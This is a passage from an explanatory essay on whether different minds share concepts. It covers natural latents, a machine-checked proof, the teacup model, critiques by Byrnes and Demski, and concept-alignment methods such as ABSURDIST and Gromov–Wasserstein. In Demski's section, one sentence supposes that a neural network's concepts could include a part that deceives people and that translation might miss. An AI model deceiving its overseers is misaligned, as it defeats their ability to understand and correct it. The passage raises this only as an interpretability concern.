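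A general proof can't rely on such simple latents. One reader of Harwood and Gillen's report gave the example of two strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent. But if each half has 1,000 bits, a latent that copies one whole string and a latent that never varies both have an error of 1,000 bits.

In July 2026 the general question was still open, although the case in which all the variables follow bell curves had been settled. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof for any two observables with finitely many values. It shows that some function of them has a total strict error at most 1,771 times the total lenient error of any latent. He had spent about a month getting AI language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument.

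A computer check guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written, which might differ from the one people intended. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and he confirmed that the proof also covers his version. Nobody has published a proof that people can follow, and Lorell declined to put this one into prose. Contributors using AI models have since reduced the factor from 1,771 to 698 and then to 96, and one of them has posted proofs for more than two observables. Lorell expects the true factor to be between 2 and 5.

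For the moths, even a factor of 96 is far too large for the theorem to help. Copying the wings always achieves a total error of 0.453 bits, so the theorem adds nothing unless the lenient errors total less than 0.005 bits, and the lowest total found here is 0.265 bits. The theorem is more useful when the observables share a lot of information. With the two half-identical strings, lenient errors of up to about 10 bits would be small enough for it to help.

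The theorem adds up the errors, and a natural strengthening that bounds each error separately is false. Suppose a label reports the moth's wings in 1% of cases, chosen at random, and is otherwise blank. Its lenient redundancy error is 0.0045 bits, though it explains very little of the dependence between the features. Any strict latent that explains at least as much has a redundancy error of at least 0.453 bits, 100 times larger, and the ratio grows without limit as the 1% shrinks. A reader found this counterexample with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5.

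None of this affects the theorems in Wentworth and Lorell, which appeared two weeks after the first proof. They use the strict conditions throughout and don't rely on the conjecture. But the two had planned the paper around the conjecture because they thought it showed that the strict definition covered everything the lenient one did. That claim lacked support for almost a year, and the new proof supports it only where the lenient errors are very small. A researcher who finds a leniently natural latent in real data should still check the strict errors directly.

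### Comparing descriptions of the same data

In discussing the 2025 paper, Wentworth acknowledged that its theorems aren't robust to small differences in predictions, but he said another version of the theory is. That version comes from the July 2024 essay *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, in which a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and the bartender points at a picture of the same drink on the menu. The problem is how they can agree on a kind of drink that neither has named. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that consider every computer program that could have produced their data and give more weight to shorter programs.

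For such learners, the length of the shortest program that produces some data can replace entropy. A latent mediates if, given the latent, knowing one observable doesn't shorten the description of another. It is redundant if a short program can compute it from each observable. The proof that a mediator determines a redundant latent works much as before, with extra terms that grow only logarithmically with the length of the data.

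Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen one message go through the channel and arrive intact. Alice needs about a million bits to describe what was sent and received. Bob needs about 50 more to say that the channel is working after all. Both descriptions contain the message once and use it twice, so the message is a natural latent for both agents. If it had arrived garbled, both would need about two million bits, and neither would have found anything shared by the two ends. In either case, their initial disagreement changes the length by about 50 bits.

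This version avoids the counterexample because its latents describe particular data, which can show whether the channel was working. One reader fairly objected that it therefore assumes both agents have seen the same data. Two people who have seen different birds don't meet this condition, even if they would make very similar predictions about the next bird.

Differences between the agents' programming languages add another error, which can be as large as the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the result doesn't constrain a single yes-or-no label, but it can still constrain a million labels taken together, because the error is then only 0.01 bits per label. No computer can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so real learners can only approximate the ideal ones.

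Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Abram Demski presented in 2025, also treats good concepts as efficient descriptions. It files each latent under the set of observables it helps describe. The latents filed under an observable must be enough to reconstruct it, and reading any group of observables should take hardly more bits than the group's entropy. For the two half-identical strings, the efficient arrangement files the 1,000 common bits under both strings and each string's other 1,000 bits under that string alone. Reading one string takes 2,000 bits, and reading both takes 3,000. Eisenstat's main result is that any two sufficiently efficient arrangements contain approximately the same information in corresponding places.

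Condensation can describe a world in which some latents concern many observables and others only a few, whereas a natural latent must account for all the dependence at once. But condensation measures efficiency by entropy, which assumes a single probability distribution, and the tiny mixtures cause the same problem as before. Alice would file a million-bit latent under both messages, and Bob would file a separate million-bit latent under each. Each agent's arrangement is almost perfectly efficient by that agent's own predictions. Both could switch to an arrangement that also records whether the message arrived intact, but each would expect to save only about a billionth of a bit.

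## Where do shared features come from, and which words can the account reach?

The theorem about natural latents applies once Alice and Bob share a set of observables. They may encode each observable differently. If Alice measures petals in centimetres and Bob in inches, they still have the same natural latents. But they must divide what they observe into the same pieces, and so far nothing explains why two separate learners would do that.

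### Dividing the world in the same places

Whether an observer needs a species label can depend on how they divide a moth into features. Alice records whether a moth's wings are spotted and whether its antennae are feathery. The two features match (spotted with feathery, or plain with plain) in 90.5% of moths, and she explains this with a species label. Bob records whether the wings are spotted and whether the antennae match the wings. Each of them can work out the other's two answers, so they can make identical predictions. But the antennae match the wings in 90.5% of spotted moths and 90.5% of plain ones, so Bob's two features are independent. He has no dependence to explain, and his natural latent is a constant. He could estimate the species from his records as well as Alice can from hers, but the naturality conditions give him no reason to.

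Bob's second feature looks contrived when it is defined in terms of wings and antennae, but in Bob's terms Alice's "feathery antennae" is the contrived one, since it means "spotted and matching, or plain and not matching". Logic alone gives no grounds for preferring either description, for much the same reason that it gives no grounds for calling two swans more alike than a swan and a duckling.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. If "wing" and "antenna" are concepts that each agent has learnt, then we need an argument that they match across agents, based on smaller features, and another argument that those features match. Wentworth usually stops this regress at location, because he is willing to assume that different agents come to share a notion of what is near what in space and time. The agents can then break any observation into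 the states of small regions at particular moments, even if they describe those states differently. This would rule out Bob's second feature, which compares two parts of the moth and so belongs to no single place.

The essay assumes this stopping point without arguing for it, but there is a reasonable case for it. Most physical influences pass from one place to its neighbours, so a learner that ignored nearness would find the world much harder to predict. Neighbouring points in a photograph also tend to have similar colours. A learner that received the points in scrambled order could recover much of the layout by noting which ones vary together.

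The agents also do not have to agree on the size of the regions. Suppose every palm-sized patch of a car's body reveals the car's colour, and the patches are independent given the colour. Then the doors and the bonnet, which consist of such patches, also reveal the colour and are independent given it.

However, things that vary together aren't always near each other. Televisions in a thousand homes show the same football match, and a learner that went only by correlation would put them side by side. People also get some of their sense of space from their bodies, because the light-sensitive cells in the eye have the same arrangement as the image that falls on them. A program that has only read text lacks this source of spatial information. Shared locality is therefore a plausible assumption about two animals that move around in the same world, but a less plausible one about two arbitrary predictors.

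### From a teacup to nouns and verbs

Wentworth and Lorell sketch a model of rigid objects, such as teacups and pebbles, to show how one might get from locations to words. They present it as an illustration and say that parts of it are missing.

1. Simulate a moving teacup as a collection of particles, each with a position and an orientation at every moment.
2. Because the cup is rigid, replace this description with a much shorter one. It consists of the cup's path, meaning the position and orientation of one reference particle over time, and the cup's shape, meaning the arrangement of the other particles relative to that one. With 1,000 particles and 1,000 moments, this reduces six million numbers to about 12,000.
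3. Treat the state of the cup at each moment as one observable. The shape doesn't change, so any single moment reveals it. If the cup moves about randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only thing about its early state that helps predict its much later state. The shape is then a natural latent over moments that are far apart.
4. Treat the whole history of each particle as one observable. Anyone who knows the shape can work out the cup's path from any one particle. Given the path, there is nothing left to learn about any particle, so the particles are trivially independent. The path is then a natural latent over particles.
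5. Collect the shapes and paths of many objects and look for clusters. A noun like "teacup" names a cluster of shapes, and a verb or phrase like "free fall" names a cluster of paths.

If Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the particles, and each has a variable that meets the conditions in step 3, the theorem implies that they have the same idea of this cup's shape. Step 5 is meant to extend this agreement from one cup to the category of cups.

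The third step depends on how the cup moves. If a cup stands in the same cupboard for years, its position lasts as long as its shape. Knowing its shape doesn't make its positions this year and next year independent, so the natural latent would have to include the cupboard as well.

Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their account. If there are two cups in the room, the definition in step 3 gives one variable describing both shapes, when we want a separate one for each cup. Describing the world as particles already assumes a way of dividing it up, although Wentworth and Lorell think one could instead describe what happens at each fixed place. The model doesn't cover adjectives, adverbs or nouns for things that bend, and nothing in the sketch is proved.

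They think the biggest gap is in step 5, because they don't say which features the agents should use to cluster shapes or paths. Suppose a cup is dropped in Paris on Monday and a stone is dropped in Rome on Friday. A learner can group the two falls together only by ignoring where and when each began and looking at how the speed changes, which in both cases is by about 9.8 metres per second every second. Location was supposed to end the regress, but here the learner has to ignore it.

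Shapes raise a similar difficulty. To compare cups patch by patch, the learner must decide which patch of a tall mug corresponds to the handle of a small cup. The patches would also not be independent within the cluster, because large cups are large all over. The measurements of setosa flowers are not independent within their cluster either.

The model also leaves open how broad a cluster should be. One reader asked how a baby who sees the family dog, Fido, and hears "Dog!" knows that the word doesn't mean Fido or animals in general. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell didn't know yet.

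In *Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell propose a way to test the scheme outside everyday language. They conjecture that people already have words for every basic type of concept that is natural in our world, even if particular concepts still lack names. An eddy in a stream should then have a shape and a path, roughly as a teacup does, allowing for the fact that the eddy bends. The conjecture would be false if researchers found a structure in fluids that was natural but that no noun, verb, adjective or short phrase could describe.

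They support the conjecture by arguing that evolution would have favoured minds that could use all the natural types, and that people have tried to put their thoughts into words for so long that language probably covers every type. A reader offered weather as a possible counterexample. People have always had good reason to understand weather, so if the concepts that work best in weather simulations seem confusing to us, those concepts may need more working memory than we have.

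Another reader doubted that eddies are regular enough to form a category, since they are short-lived and vary a lot. Wentworth answered that someone watching a video of an eddy with a random quarter hidden can guess the hidden part fairly well. The reader accepted this but asked how a listener could tell that "eddy" means the eddy and not the water, the background or the centre of the swirl. The exchange ended there. The same question arises for any word taught by pointing.

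### Which things does a noun summarise?

Wentworth and Lorell gave a different account of nouns a month after the teacup sketch, in their version of the theory for Solomonoff inductors. There they look for natural latents over whole objects and don't mention features. Their later example is the mai tai, a rum cocktail. If Alice knows all the general facts about mai tais, such as what they contain and how much the recipe varies, examining one glass tells her nothing more about another. A chemist could work out these facts by studying one or a few glasses very closely. The general facts are therefore approximately a natural latent over individual mai tais.

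| | Naturality over features | Naturality over objects |
|---|---|---|
| Observables | The parts or properties of one thing | Many separate things |
| What the latent records | Which cluster this thing belongs to | What things in the cluster are generally like |
| Mediation | The thing's features are independent given its label | The things are independent given the general facts |
| Redundancy | The label is clear with some features missing | Close study of a few things reveals the general facts |

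In a mixture model, the first account is about an item's cluster label, and the second is about the averages, spreads and other numbers that describe a cluster. One account can fail where the other holds. In the iris data, a setosa flower's sepal measurements depend on each other, which breaks the independence condition for features. But two setosa flowers could be independent of each other for someone who knew everything about how setosa flowers vary. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the two accounts can't both be correct and complete.

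The object-based account avoids having to choose features, but a learner must first know which objects to compare. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this worry in a critical 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work. He thought it sounded circular to define a window by what one can infer from other windows, though he wasn't sure the circularity was fatal. Wentworth and Lorell later proposed that a learner could search for sets of objects that share a natural latent. Most sets don't, so finding one that does would be informative.

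The search would be difficult, however, because a hundred objects have about 10^30 possible subsets. Many of the subsets that pass would also be of no interest. For example, the mai tais served on Tuesdays share the same latent as mai tais in general, so the learner should look for the largest set that passes. A real learner would need a shortcut, such as starting with objects that look alike, and then the choice of features would matter again.

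### What makes an apple and a car the same red?

In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell suggested that naturality over objects explains nouns and naturality over features explains adjectives. Any small part of a car's body shows the car's colour, and any small part of a tree contains the tree's genome. A latent over the parts of one thing therefore looks like a property of that thing, which is what adjectives usually describe.

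This gives each object a colour but doesn't explain what the redness of an apple has in common with the redness of a car. They are latents in two different models, and nothing yet makes them values of the same variable. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* presents a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell developed with this question in mind. Let P₁ be the distribution of the features of cars and P₂ that of apples, and mix them in proportions α and 1 − α:

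Q(x) = αP₁(x) + (1 − α)P₂(x).

A single rule assigns a value of the latent to whatever features appear. In the theorem's simpler version, if the latent is natural over the mixture for every α, it is natural over cars alone and over apples alone, since α can be set to 1 or 0. "Red" can then be one value of a variable that applies to both kinds of object.

A stronger version assumes only that naturality holds for one mixture and that slight changes in the proportions don't change the errors. The error for cars is then supposed to be at most the mixture's error divided by α. This is right for redundancy, because the mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the errors for cars and for apples, but it can fail for mediation.

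Suppose one kind of toy is either red on both sides or green on both sides, and another kind has one red side and one green side. In an equal mixture of the two kinds, all four colourings are equally common, so the sides are independent and a constant is an exact natural latent. Changing the proportions to 51% and 49% creates only 0.0003 bits of dependence, and the rate of change at equal proportions is zero. But among toys of either kind alone, one side determines the other, so the constant has a mediation error of 1 bit. If we instead require the error to stay the same over a range of proportions, it is the same for all proportions, and the result adds nothing to the simpler version.

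Even the simpler version doesn't guarantee a single value for red. Suppose every patch of a car is glossy and every patch of an apple is matt. In an equal mixture of cars and apples, if one patch of an object is glossy, all its other patches are too, so colour alone doesn't mediate. A latent that records both gloss and colour is natural for every mixture, but its values are "glossy red" and "matt red", and no value covers both. Requiring naturality for every mixture removes everything specific to cars or apples only if the features, such as hue, behave the same way in both kinds of object once the colour is known. The theorem therefore depends on someone having already chosen the right features.

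Wentworth and Lorell also considered looking for a large set of features, from many objects, that all reveal the same latent. They were unsure whether a learner should sort things into apples and cars and then look for colours within each group, or use colours and other properties to do the sorting. The same reader doubted there is a sharp line between nouns and adjectives here, since one could treat being a car as a property and "greenery" as a kind of thing.

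If adjectives depend on features, they may carry over less well than nouns to minds with different senses. Colour, texture and sweetness are features that human senses detect. Wentworth and Lorell note that "red" is presumably a less natural concept for someone blind from birth, and even less so for a machine or an alien with other sensors. They expect fewer problems with nouns, because a learner would have to miss many differences at once to confuse two kinds of object.

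Translation between human and machine colour concepts may fail in only one direction, though. Two red surfaces can look identical to people and still reflect different mixtures of wavelengths. A machine that measured the full spectrum would have a finer concept. It could work out the human colour from the spectrum if it knew how human eyes respond to light, but people could not recover the spectrum from "red". Temperature is less tied to one sense, since a thermometer and a hand both respond to it, even if the hand is less accurate.

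### Are concepts just what human brains learn?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gave a simpler explanation of why people understand one another. A child first builds a model that predicts what she sees and hears, and later attaches words to the latents it already contains. Her latents match other people's because all humans have nearly the same learning algorithm and live in similar surroundings. Wentworth agreed about the two stages. But Byrnes doubted that anyone could describe the latents except as whatever the human algorithm produces, and he gave a list of examples:

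| Words | What they depend on, according to Byrnes | Wentworth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "behind" | A person looking at a scene from somewhere | May need a particular sense, but probably not the human algorithm |
| "edge", "dappled" | The way the brain's visual areas process images | Researchers found detectors for such features in early image networks |
| "salient" | A mind that focuses its attention | Agrees, but thinks one could describe attention without most of the algorithm |
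| "contaminate", "much", "I'm feeling down" | Preferences, norms and spatial metaphors | Mostly agrees where the words express values |
| "butterfingers", "climbing the corporate ladder" | Analogies between situations | Agrees that analogy is central to human learning and hard to account for |
| "and", "but" | How a listener processes a sentence word by word | Agrees, but is interested in what whole sentences mean |

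Wentworth called the list some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on the subject. He suggested that someone go through many everyday expressions and guess which ones would mean the same thing to other minds.

In his answers, he defends the account for words that name visible things but largely abandons it for words that involve human values. Even his evidence about edges has limits. Byrnes pointed out that people separate textures from outlines in a way that standard image networks do not, which he attributes to the structure of the visual cortex. So learners that share a sense can still form somewhat different features.

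Both explanations predict that people will agree, so agreement between people can't decide between them. They make different predictions about learners that share our surroundings but not our brains. Soares expected such learners' concepts to diverge. He argued that if the definition of a natural concept is loose enough to include windows, a great many concepts will qualify, and which of them a mind uses will depend heavily on its structure, training and goals.

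His main technical complaint was that an earlier theorem of Wentworth's needed infinitely many variables, although there are only finitely many windows. That complaint doesn't apply to the present theorem, which works with two variables. But he also asked why a small sample of a system is so often enough to summarise what matters about it. Wentworth had taken the existence of such summaries for granted in an earlier argument, and conceded that this was a large gap. The redundancy condition leaves the same question open, because it specifies when a label can be recovered from part of the evidence but doesn't explain why windows or dogs should have labels like that.

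### Whose point of view?

Abram Demski questioned whether two agents have the same observables. A learner that predicts its own sensations has no particular reason to describe the world independently of its viewpoint. If Alice and Bob look at the same table from different angles, they are predicting different things. Each could form an objective model of the room and separately track their own position in it, but Demski suspected that people do this largely because they need to talk to one another. An ideal predictor that never had to communicate might organise everything around its own point of view.

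If Demski is right, Wentworth and Lorell have part of the explanation backwards. They use shared concepts to explain how language is possible, whereas Demski thinks the agents share language itself, because people have shaped it to translate easily into many private points of view. Wentworth said he hadn't considered this. He still wanted to understand communicable concepts first, and thought even ideal predictors might make little use of any others.

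A learner that never communicates also has a reason to form an objective model. A deer has to recognise a wolf from the front, from the side and half hidden by a tree. As the deer moves, it sees the same things from many angles, and a model of where they are is a compact way to predict all of these views. Solitary learners would therefore probably have some objective concepts, though not necessarily the same ones as speakers.

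Demski also objected to a theory that deals only with concepts two minds share. If Alice is trying to understand Bob and a step in his reasoning looks like gibberish to her, she should conclude that she has failed to understand him, not that she can leave the step out. With neural networks, leaving things out could be dangerous, because a translation might be accurate for most of what a network computes and still miss the part that deceives people. He proposed a stricter standard, under which people understand a network's concepts only if they could use the translation to do everything the network can do, including things it hasn't yet shown in tests.

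Wentworth replied that the passage was about two humans. He thought there was a substantial chance that AI systems have many concepts that are hard to translate, and largely agreed that, if so, those concepts would be the most important part of the problem.

### Things to save from a fire

Some categories don't correspond to any cluster of similar things. In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people make up to serve a purpose, such as "things to save from a burning house". Children, pets, photographs and passports may all belong to that category, though they have almost nothing in common in size, shape or material. He found that the better something serves the purpose, the better an example of the category it is. The best example of a food to eat on a diet has no calories, whereas the best example of a bird is close to the average bird.

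A calculation shows how a category of this kind fails the naturality conditions. Suppose half the things in a house are valuable and half are portable, independently of each other, and the owner would save whatever is both. The label "save" then has an entropy of 0.811 bits.

- **Mediation.** The two features are independent until we apply the label. Among the things left behind, a valuable one can't be portable, so the label creates dependence instead of explaining it. The mediation error is 0.189 bits.
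- **Redundancy.** If something isn't valuable, the owner leaves it. If it is valuable, there is an even chance that it is also portable. Seeing only one feature therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average.

The only exact natural latent over these two features is a constant. Alice's and Bob's labels can still match perfectly if they agree about what is valuable and portable and both want to save such things. Making the same predictions about the contents of the house isn't enough. If Bob would rescue his stamp collection and Alice thinks it is worthless, their categories differ even though they make the same predictions about the stamps.

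Wentworth and Lorell can partly defend their account, because it is meant for single words and short fixed phrases. They hope that the meaning of a longer expression can usually be built from the meanings of its parts. Someone can understand "things to save from a burning house", for example, without having met the category before.

But single words can also depend on people's purposes. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, so a gardener may consider a dandelion a weed while a cook wants it for a salad. Studying the plant's leaves or roots wouldn't show whether it is a weed.

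"Weed" may become natural if the observables include people. If several gardeners in a village share a taste, how one treats a dandelion shows how the others will treat it, and what remains unpredictable about each of them may be roughly independent. A learner that predicts gardeners as well as plants would then have a use for the label. Wentworth similarly said in his reply to Byrnes that an alien mind might form concepts loaded with human values to predict humans, and that it would probably have to model much of the human learning algorithm to do so.

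## Can concepts be matched by their relations to one another instead?

Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee covers only agents who predict the same observables, and some agents have none in common. Alice may know animals only by sight and Bob only by sound. Each could still find some kinds of animal more alike than others. If their patterns of similarity agree, a third person could pair Alice's concepts with Bob's without knowing what either of them perceives. Philosophers argued over a version of this idea in the 1990s.

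### Comparing the spaces of two brains

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of neural activity. Each axis of the space represents the activity of one neuron, and nearby points have similar meanings.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this theory doesn't tell us when two people's concepts are similar. Distances within Alice's space are easy to measure, but Bob's brain has a different number of neurons with different connections, so nothing determines where one of Alice's points would lie in his space. The two spaces could be the same only if their dimensions had the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was meant to explain.

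*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) argues that we can ignore the dimensions and compare the distances between responses. We show two networks the same stimuli, record their responses, and calculate the distance between every pair of responses within each network. We then correlate the two lists of distances. Rotating, shifting, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the result, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

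Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the colours in different forms, as if they belonged to species with different senses. One group received the strength of the light at 12 wavelengths as fractions, another received the same values in binary, and a third received each value as a pattern of activity across five units. A fourth group received only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. In a second experiment, they also varied the number of hidden units, the artificial neurons between input and output.

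| Networks compared | Correlation between their distances |
|---|---|
| Same input code, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Different codes for the light values | above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light values against list numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The networks hadn't just copied their inputs, because in the second experiment the distances between hidden states correlated at only 0.23 and 0.33 with the distances between inputs. But the evidence about different senses is weaker than it looks from the table. The three codes for the light values already had similar distances before any training, with a correlation of nearly 1 between two of them and about 0.6 between either of those and the binary code. The only really different code, the list number, gave the weakest agreement. Laakso and Cottrell think the 0.3 most likely reflects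 the shorter training in that experiment.

All the networks also learned the same five labels. Any two networks that group the samples by label and space the groups evenly will have much the same distances between samples. The experiment therefore shows that agents who already agree on the categories can have similar internal states, but not that they would come to agree on them.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, developed the same idea for neuroscience, where researchers want to compare a model with a brain but don't know which unit of the model corresponds to which measurement. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have since shown that such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanism. For instance, one network might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water around them. If every ship in the test photographs is at sea, the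 distances between representations of the photographs could be very similar in both networks, and the networks could still disagree about a ship in dry dock.

### Does a similar arrangement mean a similar thought?

Churchland considered Laakso and Cottrell's result a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question. The axes of a network's space are neurons, whereas the axes of a space of meanings would be properties such as hardness or weight. Two brains might have similarly arranged states that are about different things, and anyone who denies this needs an argument. Assuming that thoughts are physical isn't enough, because that implies at most that identical kinds of brain state go with identical thoughts. It implies nothing about similar arrangements in brains of different sizes.

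Fodor and Lepore imagine someone, Alice, whose concepts have only three dimensions: hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Bob has these dimensions too and puts rocks in the same place on all three, but he also has a dimension for how alive things are, and he thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that Alice and Bob have similar concepts of a rock. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that one can find the smaller space inside the larger one. It is a weaker objection to correlating distances, because Bob's rocks would lie unusually close to his animals, which would affect the correlation. But a correlation doesn't establish how much two people's concepts can differ and still count as similar.

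The same problem arises whenever people know different facts. If Alice knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and Bob has never heard of Guadalajara, do they have similar concepts of Nebraska? Calvo Garzón (2003) argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that Churchland can't use Laakso and Cottrell's simulations to answer this challenge. Their networks are a poor test of it because they all learned from the same set of colour samples.

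Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings can replace identical ones. A man in a coma on his deathbed is in a state similar to death, but it would be false to say he is dead. Someone who wants a diamond may refuse an imitation, however good. Similarity also isn't transitive. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat isn't much like an explosion.

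One response is to let the outside world help determine what a state is about. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) treats the clusters that form in a network's activity as the carriers of content, and holds that the network's inputs and outputs help determine what that content is. This gives up on comparing minds by their internal relations alone.

Another response is to look for a relation stricter than similarity but looser than identity. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, call it correspondence. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John has a crocodile concept that fits hers better. Their mushroom concepts can correspond even if Joan knows that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes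 they grow from seeds. Two people need correspondence to talk to each other, even if a full theory of meaning needs more.

### Matching three concepts without labels

Laakso and Cottrell knew which state belonged to which colour sample. Finding the right pairs is harder when none are known in advance. Suppose Alice has the concepts cup, mug and bucket. In her mind, cup and mug are 1 unit apart, mug and bucket 2, and cup and bucket 3. Bob has three concepts that we know only as X, Y and Z. His Y and Z are 1 unit apart, X and Z 2, and X and Y 3.

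Alice's three concepts can be paired with Bob's in six ways. We can score each pairing by comparing the three distances in Alice's mind with the corresponding distances in Bob's, squaring the differences and adding them up. The last column shows the scores when all the distances in both minds are equal.

| Cup | Mug | Bucket | Mismatch with distances 1, 2 and 3 | Mismatch with equal distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
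| Y | Z | X | 0 | 0 |
| Z | Y | X | 2 | 0 |
| X | Z | Y | 2 | 0 |
| X | Y | Z | 6 | 0 |
| Z | X | Y | 6 | 0 |
| Y | X | Z | 8 | 0 |

Only one pairing fits if the distances are 1, 2 and 3, but all six fit perfectly if the distances are equal. In that case, no algorithm could do better than guessing. If we learned that Bob's word for Y means "cup", two pairings would remain, and we would need the meaning of a second word to choose between them.

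A perfect fit can also be a coincidence. Suppose Bob's concepts are three stations on a straight railway line, with 1 km between the first and second and 2 km between the second and third. These distances are the same as those between Alice's containers, so the two sets of concepts match perfectly.

### A program that finds the pairs

Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program, ABSURDIST, that looks for correspondences using only the distances between concepts within each mind. For every concept q of Alice's and every concept x of Bob's, it stores a number C(q, x) between 0 and 1 for the strength of the support for pairing them. These numbers start near 0.5. The program then repeats two steps.

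1. It raises C(q, x) if q's distances to other concepts resemble x's. The support for the pair is

   R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (k − 1),

   where D is distance, k is the number of concepts in the smaller system, and the sum runs over every other concept r of Alice's and y of Bob's. A resemblance between two distances therefore counts for more if the program already favours pairing r with y.
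2. It lowers C(q, x) if q has other strong candidates in Bob's mind, or x has other strong candidates in Alice's.

Because each matched pair supports the others, the program can sometimes tell apart concepts that look interchangeable. In one test, two of Alice's five concepts had the same four distances to the rest (187, 278, 333 and 400), though to different concepts. ABSURDIST still matched both correctly every time, because once it had matched their neighbours, it could tell the two apart by their distances to each neighbour.

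In their main tests, Goldstone and Rogosky represented Alice's concepts as points placed at random in a square 1,000 units wide. Bob's concepts were copies of these points with small random shifts. The researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and counted how often the program matched every concept correctly.

| Noise | Concepts in each mind | All matched correctly | Expected from random pairing |
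|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | under 50% | 16.7% |
| 0.3% | 5 | 74% | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 92% | less than one in a trillion |
| 0.6% | 3 | 23% | 16.7% |
| 0.6% | 15 | 17% | less than one in a trillion |

When there is little noise, large systems of concepts are easier to match than small ones, even though they have far more possible wrong matchings. Three concepts have only three distances between them, while fifteen have 105, so each concept's position is much more distinctive.

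However, the noise in these tests is tiny. Noise of 0.6% presumably means shifts of about 6 units on a scale of 1,000, and two people's judgements of similarity surely differ by more than that. The weakness comes partly from the program's formula, which treats distances that differ by even 5 units as almost completely unlike, since e^(−5) is less than 0.01. A search for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch would usually succeed at this noise level, because random points are typically much further apart than 6 units.

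Real minds also don't contain the same concepts. Joan may know about truffles but not morels, and John the reverse. In one example, two systems shared three concepts and each had one extra. ABSURDIST matched the shared concepts and left the extras unmatched. It also found a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven.

A single outside hint can improve the whole translation. With 15 concepts and 0.6% noise, ABSURDIST paired 31% of the concepts correctly on average. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair a head start. Helping that pair alone could have raised the average to at most 35.6%, but it rose much further. Such a hint could be a shared word or a feature that both people can perceive.

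Relations besides similarity can also help match concepts. Feng, Goldstone and Menkov (2005) extended the program to several kinds of relation, including ones with a direction, in *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation*. If fox, rabbit and grass are equally far apart in both minds, similarity alone leaves six possible ways to match them. But if Alice and Bob both know that foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass, only one remains.

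### From random points to words and colours

Brett Roads and Bradley Love (2020), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, looked for such patterns in real data. They built one system of concepts from text, based on which words tend to occur near one another, and others from images and audio. They then scored possible pairings by how well the similarities in one system correlated with those in the other. Pairings that matched more concepts correctly tended to score higher, and adding concepts or systems made the problem easier. The concepts that children learn early were especially easy to align. A child could therefore get some help in learning words from the overall pattern, as well as from people pointing at things.

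This evidence is limited as a test of whether different minds share concepts, because people had labelled the images and so both systems used human categories from the start. Roads and Love showed that the right pairing tends to stand out once someone has scored it, but finding it is hard because 30 concepts already allow about 2.7 × 10^32 pairings.

Gromov–Wasserstein alignment makes the search more manageable by allowing partial matches. Instead of pairing each concept with exactly one other, it lets the program assign shares. If Tᵢₖ is the share that links Alice's concept i to Bob's concept k, the program looks for the shares that minimise

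Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Tᵢₖ × Tⱼₗ,

where D holds Alice's distances, D′ holds Bob's, and the sum runs over all i and j in her mind and all k and l in his. The shares of each concept must add up to a fixed total, so that none is left out. If every concept goes entirely to one partner, this is the mismatch score from the three-concept example, apart from a constant factor. Shares can change gradually, so a program can start with a rough match and improve it step by step. Like the EM algorithm, it can get stuck, so researchers usually try many starting points.

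Genji Kawakita and colleagues (2025), in *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?*, used this method on people's judgements of how similar 93 colours are, which covered 4,278 pairs. There are about 10^144 ways to match one set of 93 colours with another. They pooled the judgements within groups of people and gave the program no information about which colour was which. The program correctly matched colours between groups with typical colour vision, but could not match them between colour-blind people and people with typical vision.

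The success with typical vision depends on irregularities in how similar people judge different colours to be. If hues were evenly spaced around a circle and nothing else distinguished them, turning the circle by a third would move red to where green was without changing any distances, and the program couldn't distinguish the turned circle from the original. The pooled judgements evidently lack this symmetry. But pooling hides differences between individuals, so the result doesn't show that any two people with typical vision would match.

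The failure with colour-blind people shows that their colours are related to one another differently from other people's, so relations alone can't match the two sets. Colour-blind people can still share colour words with others, because they can learn the words from other cues, which the test deliberately removed.

### A meeting of minds

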